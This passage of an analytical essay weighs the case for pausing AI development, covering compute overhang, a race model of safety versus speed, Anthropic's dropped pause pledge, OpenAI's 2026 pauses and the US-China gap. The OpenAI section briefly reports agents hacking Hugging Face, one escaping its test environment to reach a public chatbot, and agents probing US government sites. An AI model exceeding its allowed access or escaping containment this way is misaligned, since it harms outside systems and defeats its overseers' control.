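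Even people who mostly accept the person-affecting view may have reason to wait longer. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months, but waiting five years instead shortens average remaining life by only about 2% and cuts the launch risk from 19% to 12%. One reader of Bostrom's paper calculated that people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. Across all the cases in the basic model, the wait rose by at least four years. The calculation assumes that people would make this sacrifice, but if they would, a modest concern for the future can outweigh most of the case for hurrying.

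### If future people count too

On an impersonal view, the death of one generation matters less than the loss of every generation after it. Bostrom took this view in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" and argued that even very long delays in technological progress can in theory be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. If civilization could last a billion years, a century of delay would use up only one ten-millionth of that time, so a tiny improvement in the chance of survival would make up for it.

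Besides the lost time, a century of delay exposes humanity to other extinction risks. At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction during the delay is almost 10%, so waiting must reduce the launch risk by more than that to be worthwhile. Binder's rule accounts for this background risk. The table shows how long to wait if the launch risk starts at 50%.

| What people want to protect | Yearly danger while waiting | Wait at 1% safety progress | Wait at 10% | Wait at 50% |
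|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lives of people now alive | 2.5% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Humanity's survival, in a fairly safe world | 0.1% | 170 years | 38 years | 8 years |
| Humanity's survival, in a dangerous world | 1% | 3 months | 17 years | 5 years |

If safety progress is slow, people who care only about those now alive should launch advanced AI immediately, while people who want to protect humanity's long future may want to wait 170 years. But such a long wait makes sense for the second group only if the world can be kept fairly safe from other dangers in the meantime. If those dangers are great enough, even that group should hardly wait at all. Nobody can directly measure the risk of extinction from these dangers, because humanity has never gone extinct.

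Matthew Barnett challenges the use of the paper "Astronomical Waste" to justify delaying AI. He argues that an asteroid that killed everyone might leave the universe without any civilization, but AI systems that replaced humanity could build one. If those systems had experiences that mattered morally, a strict utilitarian should count their happiness too. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on a non-utilitarian preference for the human species. He agrees that killing everyone now alive would be terrible. But he thinks the interests of living people favor acceleration if the risk of extinction is fairly low, for example below 15%, because advanced AI could extend their lives.

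One reply is that AI systems would probably not care about the things humans value, so the future they built would be worse. Barnett asks whose values should be the standard, and points out that humans disagree too. He accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay by showing that AI systems would lack consciousness or cause immense suffering, but he thinks the usual arguments for delay rarely provide evidence of either. In his view, without evidence about what AI systems will be like, their civilization is as likely to be better than ours as worse.

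His challenge has to be quite strong to remove the case for waiting. In the fairly safe world, with an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait would be 38 years if a future run by misaligned AI were worth nothing. The wait would be 31 years if that future were worth half as much as a human one, and 16 years if it were worth 90% as much. An immediate launch would be best only if it were worth more than about 98% as much. Giving AI civilization substantial value is therefore not enough to justify launching immediately in this scenario, although true neutrality between the two futures would be.

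Barnett's figure of 15% for living people also depends on how quickly safety improves. In Bostrom's basic model, a 15% risk justifies an immediate launch if safety progress is 10% a year. If progress is 50% a year, people now alive should wait about two years.

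## Whether postponed progress returns faster

In the calculations about waiting, a year of delay counts as a year gained. A pause gains less than that if developers catch up afterward, and it could do harm if they catch up suddenly. Both worries concern overhang, the unused computing power or know-how that builds up during a pause.

### How an overhang builds up

An AI model's abilities depend mainly on how much computing power goes into its training and how efficiently the developer uses it. More chips and money increase computing power, while better algorithms and training data increase efficiency. Researchers multiply the two to get *effective compute*. If a new method halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, a developer with the same chips has twice the effective compute.

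A limit on training stops developers from building larger models, but chips, methods and money may keep accumulating. Companies still buy chips to serve their customers, and could use them for training once the limit ends. This stock of chips is called a *hardware overhang*. Researchers also keep testing ideas on small models and improving their data, which creates an *algorithmic overhang*.

*Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If growth continued at that rate during a two-year training pause, chip makers would be selling about 6 times as much computing power at the end as at the start. If the pause slowed growth to 1.3-fold a year, they would be selling about 1.7 times as much. Growth would be roughly 1.3-fold if yearly spending on chips stayed the same and only computing power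 per dollar improved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts that improvement at 1.3-fold a year, though Epoch AI's newer estimate is 1.49-fold.

Ordinary progress provides a baseline for the jump this would allow. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. If better algorithms multiply that by another 3, effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year. In the table, the largest training run after the pause is assumed to grow in line with chip sales.

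| During a two-year pause | Chip supply | Efficiency of algorithms | Jump in effective compute | Equivalent in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms advance as before | 6 times | 9 times | 56 times | 18 months |
| Chips advance as before, algorithms stop | 6 times | no change | 6 times | 8 months |
| Chip growth falls to 1.3-fold, algorithms advance as before | 1.7 times | 9 times | 15 times | 12 months |
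| Chip growth falls to 1.3-fold, algorithms stop | 1.7 times | no change | 1.7 times | 2 months |

In the first case, developers who used the whole overhang at once would make 18 months of progress, so the two-year pause would delay later models by only six months. In the last case, the pause would delay them by 22 months.

The cases with slower chip growth are somewhat too favorable to a pause, because companies can also train on chips they already own. If sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year and then slowed to 1.3-fold, the world's total stock of AI computing power would still grow about 3.4-fold in two years, assuming nobody retired old chips. The jump in the last row would then equal about five months of progress instead of two.

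AI doesn't get further in any of these cases than it would have without the pause. People get two more years to study the old models, but up to 18 months less to study the stronger, intermediate models that would have followed.

### How fast algorithms improve

The table depends heavily on the 3-fold figure for algorithms, which is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, derived it from the falling cost of running models that reach a given benchmark score, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei guessed about 4-fold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold for training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that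 the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every two months.

A higher figure makes the jump much larger but hardly changes how much time a pause gains. At 10-fold a year, the jump would be 625-fold instead of 56-fold. But ordinary progress would also be faster, so the jump would equal about 20 months of it, up from 18.

In a discussion of *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a forum post that defends pauses, one commenter calculated that a three-year pause could end in a 32,000-fold jump. The commenter assumed that a dollar would buy 64 times as much computing power, that algorithms would also improve 64-fold, and that companies would double their spending on the largest training run every year. At Epoch AI's rate, a dollar would buy only about 3.3 times as much computing power after three years. The total jump would then be about 700-fold if algorithms improved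 3-fold a year, or about 26,000-fold, close to the commenter's figure, if they improved 10-fold a year.

These estimates also assume that algorithms would improve as fast during a pause as before it, but much of the measured improvement may come from building larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), another paper led by Gundlach, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If most progress comes from a few methods that help more in larger training runs, a limit on training size would slow algorithmic progress as well. But the paper extrapolates from its experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger, and leading models take even more computing power, so the pattern may not hold for them.

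A method of this kind could also add to the overhang. Researchers might find it during a pause, see only a modest gain in small models, and get a much larger one when big training runs resumed. They would not know beforehand which methods would improve this way, since many that look good in small tests fail in large ones. Developers would probably need time to find the ones that work at scale, which would spread the jump over several training runs.

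Better data may explain much of the remaining progress. Companies can filter their data and use existing models to write new examples without training anything larger, so a cap on the biggest training runs would do little to stop this work.

### Why a jump could be worse than steady progress

Nora Belrose's case against a pause relies on the danger of sudden jumps in capability. When progress is gradual, each system is only a little more capable than the last, and developers can use well-tested older AIs to help align the new one. After a large enough jump, the new system might outthink its developers and all their trusted AIs combined, and the developers might be unable to correct a mistake. Belrose thought even a moderately sudden advance was much riskier than a gradual one.

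She expected gradual progress without a pause because each further improvement takes a multiple of the computing power the last one took. A pause on software alone would interrupt this pattern while chips kept improving. In her example, computing power per dollar doubled every two and a half years, a 16-fold gain over a ten-year pause. At Epoch AI's newer rate, the gain would be more than 50-fold.

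In the growth model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, faster development adds to the total danger only if the yearly danger rises more than in proportion to speed. If the yearly danger rises with the square of speed, making 18 months of progress in six months triples the total danger. Safety work during the pause would then have to remove more than two thirds of that danger for the pause to lower the total. Belrose in effect claims that danger does rise more than in proportion to speed, but nobody has measured how much more.

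A rapid catch-up could even reduce risk if most of the danger comes from having powerful models in the world rather than from the step up to stronger ones. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. In the model, going through this period at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety researchers learn nothing in that time. This is because the early models are not very dangerous to live with, and the extra chips available after the pause let developers pass more quickly through the later, more dangerous levels. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because people live with a dangerous model while it lasts. The result assumes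 that danger from development rises only in proportion to speed, an assumption Belrose would dispute.

### Whether other technologies caught up

Overhang should also show up outside AI, wherever something held a technology back while its main inputs kept improving. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for such cases in several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database of 135 technologies, most with costs and production over time. It looked for a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause such as war or regulation, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. It also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again. Its summary reports no examples of overhang.

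The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other uses, and hardly resumed until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. When drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend.

Fiber-optic cables fit the expected pattern better on a graph, where progress paused and then returned fully to the trend. But it paused because the next generation of cables needed three improvements at once. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, each time engineers found a better design. Neither case shows what happens when a government holds a technology back.

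The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing it. AI Impacts found no usable price data, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost. Supporters of looser nuclear power regulation hope that construction costs could return to their 1960s level, but they do not predict that costs would fall to where they would have been if the 1960s trend had continued.

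In the LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, readers proposed the Washington Naval Treaty as another example. The treaty limited warships between the world wars, and the US Navy then grew enormously during the second. One commenter calculated that US aircraft carrier strength had risen about 8-fold by 1945, counting small carriers as less than a full one. The study's author checked naval tonnage figures and found a possible overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers, and considered the data too unreliable to use. The United States would also have built many ships for the war without any treaty.

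The study shows that progress does not usually catch up after a pause, but it is weaker evidence about AI than its several hundred graphs suggest. Very few of them show a pause with an outside cause during which the inputs kept improving. The graph of the land speed record does, and a partial catch-up followed. A reader of AI Impacts' blog objected that many technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper during a pause. However, racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, whereas AI companies are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so a pause could slow the improvement in computing power that would create the overhang.

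### Whether a pause would slow the chip industry

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* bases its main reply on this point. If a pause made AI less profitable, investors would put less money into chip factories, chip design and research, and fewer people would enter the field. Progress after the pause would then start with less of every input. The post adds that an overhang takes time to use up, since developers must still do many steps in order. An overhang is harmful, it argues, only if developers use it up much faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause.

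Commenters replied that a cap on large training runs would leave most demand for chips in place, because companies would still need them to run existing models. This objection has grown stronger since 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year. Very large data centers also take about two years to build, so many of those under construction at the start of a two-year pause would open by its end. A short pause would therefore have little effect on the supply of chips, but a pause of five or ten years could have a large effect.

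Leicht, who thinks the overhang is small today, expects a pause to ruin AI companies' finances. If he is right, a pause would also shrink the hardware overhang, because companies without investors cannot keep buying chips. A critic of pauses can fear a collapse in investment or a huge stock of new chips, but the first would make the second less likely. Algorithms could still advance after a collapse, though with less money for experiments.

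### Lifting a limit gradually

Governments could avoid much of the jump by raising the limit in steps. In Gan's model, computing power quadruples every year, and a company normally spends half of it on making AI more capable. After a one-year pause, the company could follow its original path a year late with only an eighth of its computing power, leaving the rest for safety research or customers. With chip supply growing 2.5-fold a year, a company that normally used half its chips to make AI more capable would need about 8% of them after a two-year pause.

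This removes only the hardware overhang. Gan assumes that AI does not get more capable while research on capabilities is paused, so no new methods accumulate. If algorithms had become 9 times as efficient during the two years, regulators would have to cut the share again, to about 1%, and would need to know how much the methods had improved.

Belrose doubted that governments would manage a careful release. As countries outside the pause caught up, pressure would grow to end it quickly. Even during a gradual release, the hardware developers could legally use would improve faster than it would have without a pause.

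### When AI does the research

Another reply is that automated AI research may cause jumps in progress far larger than any caused by an overhang. If AI systems sped up research tenfold, they could make 18 months of ordinary progress in less than two months. Someone who expects this should worry more about preventing the jump that would come without a pause than about the smaller one at the end of a pause.

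But an overhang could also make automated research faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this argument against Plan A, under which the United States and China hold back algorithmic progress during the 2030s while total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each 10-fold increase makes an *intelligence explosion*, a runaway period of AI improving AI, about 5 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year could therefore take about two weeks if the agreement broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040. Whoever broke the agreement could also start using the methods it had banned.

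By the same estimate, the 6-fold growth in chip supply from the two-year pause would speed up an intelligence explosion about 3.6 times, so a year of progress would take a little over three months. If supply grew only 1.7-fold, the same progress would take about eight months.

A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that some research takes time no matter how many chips are available. A week-long experiment, for example, gives no final result until the week is over. This makes an explosion within a day hard to believe, but it is a weaker objection to one that takes two weeks or three months.

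How much the extra speed matters depends on what would have happened without a pause. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster could hardly make things worse. The danger is greatest if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an explosion, because a pause that let chips pile up would end that shortage. The Epoch AI newsletter considers such a shortage fairly likely to hold automated research back, and gives only about a 15% chance that automating AI research would make algorithms 100,000 times as efficient within a year.

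Plan A's planners know about this problem. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo's answer is to destroy the computing power built since the agreement if the agreement fails. Each country would put its new data centers in a third country, where its rival could disable or bomb them. Forethought doubts that a government would go through with it, since it would lose its own data centers in return. Forethought leans toward limiting chips first and letting algorithms improve slowly, because governments can easily add chips later but would find it very hard to give chips up.

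### Which pauses have most to fear from overhang

The argument is strongest against a pause of several years that caps only the largest training runs, leaves chip production and smaller experiments alone, and ends all at once. One commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* thought this was the only kind of pause campaigners could realistically hope for. Trailing companies could also use such a pause to catch up with the leaders, so more companies would be ready to race when it ended.

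The collapse of an international agreement is dangerous for a similar reason, since nobody can then lift the limits gradually. The longer the agreement has lasted, the more chips and banned methods are likely to have accumulated.

A pause of a few months carries much less risk of a sudden jump. If chips and algorithms kept advancing as before, a six-month pause would end in a jump of less than 3-fold in effective compute, compared with 15-fold growth in an ordinary year. But developers could make up about four and a half of the six months afterward, so the pause would gain very little unless it came when safety researchers could use it especially well.

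A worldwide freeze on new data centers would leave almost no hardware overhang, because companies would have nowhere to run additional chips. Developers would still improve algorithms on existing machines, but they could use each improvement as they found it instead of waiting for the freeze to end.

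## Who carries on when others slow down

Overhang can cause trouble even if every developer stops at once. If only some stop, much also depends on who keeps training.

A voluntary slowdown can shift the lead to less careful companies because the most careful ones stop first, a concern raised in the 2023 debate. Customers, investors and researchers may also move to these rivals while the careful companies wait. A national law can prevent this within its own country but not abroad.

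This selection effect makes the outcome worse only if the slowdown lasts long enough for a more dangerous rival to take the lead. The resulting harm must also outweigh any safety gained by slowing down.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers give up to win when several teams race to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

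Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). It has no reason to overtake as long as

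*s* − Δ ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, Δ, divided by the level of enmity, *e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as *e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.4, the risk of disaster is 60%. Halving the lead raises the risk to 80%, while halving the enmity instead lowers it to 20%.

A leader that slows down to be careful gives up some of its lead for safety, which improves the outcome until it gives up too much. The table shows what happens if the leader commits to a fixed level of safety when there are two teams, full enmity and a lead of 0.4.

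| Leader's safety | Who wins | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.6 | Second team | just under 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.8 | Second team | just under 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | Second team | just under 0.6 | 40% |

Raising the leader's level of precaution from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the risk, because the leader then loses to a team that had to cut its own precautions to win. But if the leader takes every precaution, the second team can win fairly safely, and the risk is lower than when the leader wins. This result depends on there being only two teams. If a third team were as capable as the second, those two would drop all their precautions to beat each other, and disaster would be certain. Slowing the leader is therefore most dangerous when several rivals of similar strength are close behind it.

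Armstrong and his coauthors also found that information can make a race more dangerous. The next table shows the risk of disaster when the largest possible lead equals the speed a team would gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
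| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

A team that knows nothing about its position has less reason to take risks than one that knows it is behind. More competitors also usually increase the danger, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and build trust.

The model assumes that all teams are equally careful by nature and cut precautions only to win. If a rival cared less about disaster, it would be more dangerous for the leader to fall behind. The model also leaves out safety research that improves with time or spreads to other teams, both of which would make a slowdown more useful. It can therefore identify conditions that make slowing the leader dangerous, but not estimate the real risk.

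### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

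Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving AI that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good. The new promises fit the race model, in which a leader can be careful only while it is well ahead.

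Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he rejects the idea that every AI company would be more careful if its rivals were. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a lone pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning".

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would alarm the public, because Anthropic may be unable to prove that its models are dangerous. In May 2025 the company strengthened its protections against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A pause in this "grey zone" might look like a false alarm, and might help rivals raise money and recruit staff. Karnofsky thinks the leading company would be the most credible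 one to propose that everyone stop. He accepts that a lone pause could be right in some circumstances, but doesn't trust anyone to define them in advance.

Anthropic (2026) also justified the change by saying that one company might be unable to meet the old policy's later requirements. For example, the research organization RAND thinks that protecting models from the most capable state hackers is currently impossible, and that companies would need help from national security agencies to do it.

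Critics objected most to the broken promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) argues that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes later agreements between companies or governments harder. The old policy's escape clause applied only if another developer had crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, but Anthropic is now willing to cross such a threshold first.

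Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He still considers the old policy unworkable and would prefer Anthropic to stop building stronger models and campaign for a general pause. Yudkowsky said he had never believed the promise.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, take a more favorable view. They prefer honesty about competition to a promise that the company would not keep. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it could have forced a costly pause. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and they think a real pause could have been a credible warning. They add that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

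Anthropic's decision to ease its safety restrictions shows that competition can weaken a safety commitment even at a company that built its reputation on caution. It is much weaker evidence that pausing alone would have made the world less safe, because Anthropic never paused. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. OpenAI stopped some of its work later that year anyway.

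### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI disclosed this on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), smaller training runs were continuing, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

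Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not join in. A few days earlier, it had said that it would not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The next pause followed an incident on September 20, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and reached a public chatbot. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training Again* (2026) reports that the company stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools, while ChatGPT stayed available. OpenAI announced the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.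 OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the pause ended on October 1.

Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic published its safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Google released four models in the seven weeks to November 18. In late October, one of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of model ability. By November 18, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second.

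These pauses are small natural experiments in what happens when one leading company stops. OpenAI remained one of the leading companies, so a company can evidently stop some of its work for two weeks without falling far behind. But we can learn almost nothing about longer pauses from such short ones. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it grows about 11% in two weeks, which would be hard to detect among the ordinary differences between models. Before OpenAI stopped, rivals had also already planned and trained much of what they released that autumn.

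The comparison has other problems. OpenAI paused only part of its work, and did so after security failures that could have changed its plans anyway. Beijing Business Today also reports that Anthropic stopped nonessential training after incidents of its own, which would mean at least one rival was slowing down too.

A pause may even help a company compete. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused. A company may therefore have reason to pause to keep staff who care about safety, though it also risks losing them if it falls behind.

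### How far China is behind

If the US government slowed every American company, the most important remaining rivals would be Chinese. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

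Neither figure measures the gap between the two countries exactly, because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese companies increasingly keep their best models closed too. A foreign government planning its response to an American pause would care about those hidden models.

Anthropic wants a much larger lead. Its essay *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped Chinese companies from getting around export controls. The company fears that the Chinese government would use advanced AI for repression and military power. It also argues that a close race leaves companies less time to test their models and makes governments reluctant to regulate. A large lead, it says, would leave time for testing and regulation and would give the United States more influence in talks with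 China about safety.

Anthropic's evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions comes from published tests. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In a US government test using a common way around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These tests concern misuse by customers, so they are weaker evidence of how a Chinese company would handle a superintelligence that might escape its control.

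The evidence on export controls is stronger for chips than for models. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese chip maker Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies say a chip shortage holds them back, and some blame the controls for it.

Chinese models remain close behind American ones despite US export controls on chips. Anthropic attributes this to talented researchers and several ways around the controls. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in Southeast Asia on chips they could not legally import. Chinese companies also use *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers, and Anthropic accuses them of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers.

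The controls may be slowing China considerably even though it lags by only a few months, since nobody knows how small the lag would be without them. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in keeping them behind.

Tighter controls increase the lead, but they could also increase enmity. In the race model, if the lead doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity doubled from 0.5 to 1, the leader would still choose a safety level of 0.4. Axios reports that Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of losing might lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

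### What safety rules cost in the race

Most safety rules are much milder than a pause. The main American proposals of 2025 required companies to test their models, publish safety plans and protect whistleblowers. Alexander (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimates that these proposals would add about 1% to training costs. He allows another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits and technology to track where chips are.

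At the time, he estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power for AI as China, which he considered equal to a lead of one or two years. Adding 2% to costs would reduce that to about 9.8 times as much, so by his conversion the rules would shorten the US lead by about three to six days.

Chip exports matter far more in this calculation. Alexander cites an estimate that large-scale sales of advanced chips to China could reduce the American advantage in new computing power to about twofold, which would amount to a lead of only about four to seven months. He calls some opponents of safety regulation inconsistent for warning about losing to China while supporting those sales.

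Some safety rules could even increase the lead. Better security at data centers would make it harder for foreign spies to steal models, and tracking AI chips would make them harder to smuggle. Tracking would also help inspectors enforce an international pause.

His estimate is a good answer to people who oppose every safety rule because of China, but it can't show that a one-sided pause would have little effect on the American lead. A year-long American pause would shrink that lead by up to 12 months, about a hundred times as much as the rules he considered. His conversion from chips to time may also be too generous, since Chinese models are now only about three months behind by Raschka's measure.

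### Whether an American slowdown would slow China too

Chinese companies would not necessarily continue at full speed if American ones slowed down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill, and worse algorithms and models to steal. The AI Futures Project researchers therefore think it may be good for the United States to start with domestic regulation and seek an international agreement afterward.

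Anthropic's account of how Chinese companies keep up supports this argument, although Anthropic uses it to call for tighter controls. The more Chinese progress depends on American models, the more it should slow when American models stop improving.

However, copying is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead. Suppose Chinese companies are three months behind when every American company pauses for a year. They may catch up in three months by copying existing American models, but after that they have nothing better to copy. The table compares what happens if they then continue at full or half speed.

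| After a 12-month American pause | Full speed after catching up | Half speed after catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese lead | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| Delay to the world's most advanced models | 3 months | 7.5 months |

The copying argument is therefore more reassuring for people who mainly want AI to advance more slowly than for people who want the United States to stay ahead. The delay is more than twice as long at half speed, but China takes the lead in both cases. The half-speed figure is only an assumption. Chinese researchers also develop their own methods, and they might receive more money and chips once their government saw a chance to lead.

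American companies could protect more of their lead by making their models harder to copy before they slowed down. They could block fraudulent accounts, improve security and keep their strongest models inside the company. But keeping models secret would make it harder for outsiders to check how dangerous the models are.

### How large a lead has to be

If rivals keep going at full speed, a leader that pauses alone avoids the selection effect only if its lead is longer than the pause. It also needs extra time to restart its work and in case it has misjudged its rivals. If it slows down instead of stopping, it loses as much of its lead as its progress falls behind schedule, so a year at half speed uses up six months.

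By this standard, a single company can safely stop for a few weeks at most. First place on Artificial Analysis's index changed hands within three weeks in autumn 2026, although a company's unreleased models may give it a longer lead than the index shows. If China is three months behind, all American companies together could stop for perhaps two months. With the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic wants, they could stop for most of a year or longer. Plan A requires a decade, which is longer than any lead that anyone expects would allow.

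The leader also has to know how far ahead it is. Karnofsky warns that it is very hard to assess rivals' safety measures, and often even the abilities of models they use internally. Suppose that for a careful leader, launching would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and each month of pause lowers that risk by two percentage points. If a less careful rival takes the lead, the risk is 40%. The leader knows only that its lead is equally likely to be anything from one month to six.

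The leader's best choice is to pause for one month, which lowers the risk to 18%. Pausing for two months raises the overall risk to about 21%, because the rival then has a one-in-five chance of taking the lead. If the leader knew the exact size of its lead, it could pause until just before losing it, and the risk would fall to 13% on average. Better information about rivals could therefore make a one-sided slowdown longer and safer.

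Information about capabilities can also encourage rivals to take risks, as in the race model. Proof that rivals are keeping an agreement to slow down is more clearly useful, because it removes the fear that they are secretly catching up. Such proof could satisfy one of Anthropic's conditions for delaying, which depends on strong evidence about competitors' safety.

Condon reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to share information on AI dangers and coordinate safety efforts. That is much less than letting inspectors into each other's data centers, and Trump later said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

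With reliable inspections, the leader's lead would only have to cover the time needed to discover that a rival had resumed and to respond, rather than the whole slowdown. If inspectors needed one month to notice and the leader needed another month to restart, a lead of a little over two months would be enough, whether the slowdown lasted one year or ten. The present American lead might be just long enough. But if the rival used automated research that sped up progress tenfold, it could make 20 months of ordinary progress in those two months. Inspectors would then have to detect cheating within days, or the leader would need a lead of nearly two years.

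## What different limits push developers to do instead

A company barred from training larger models still has rivals to compete with, so it will use its chips and researchers for whatever the rule allows. A limit therefore changes what kind of AI companies build as well as how fast they build it. A slowdown can make things worse if developers switch to methods more dangerous than the ones they gave up.

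Developers would respond differently to each of Leicht's three tools for pacing AI.

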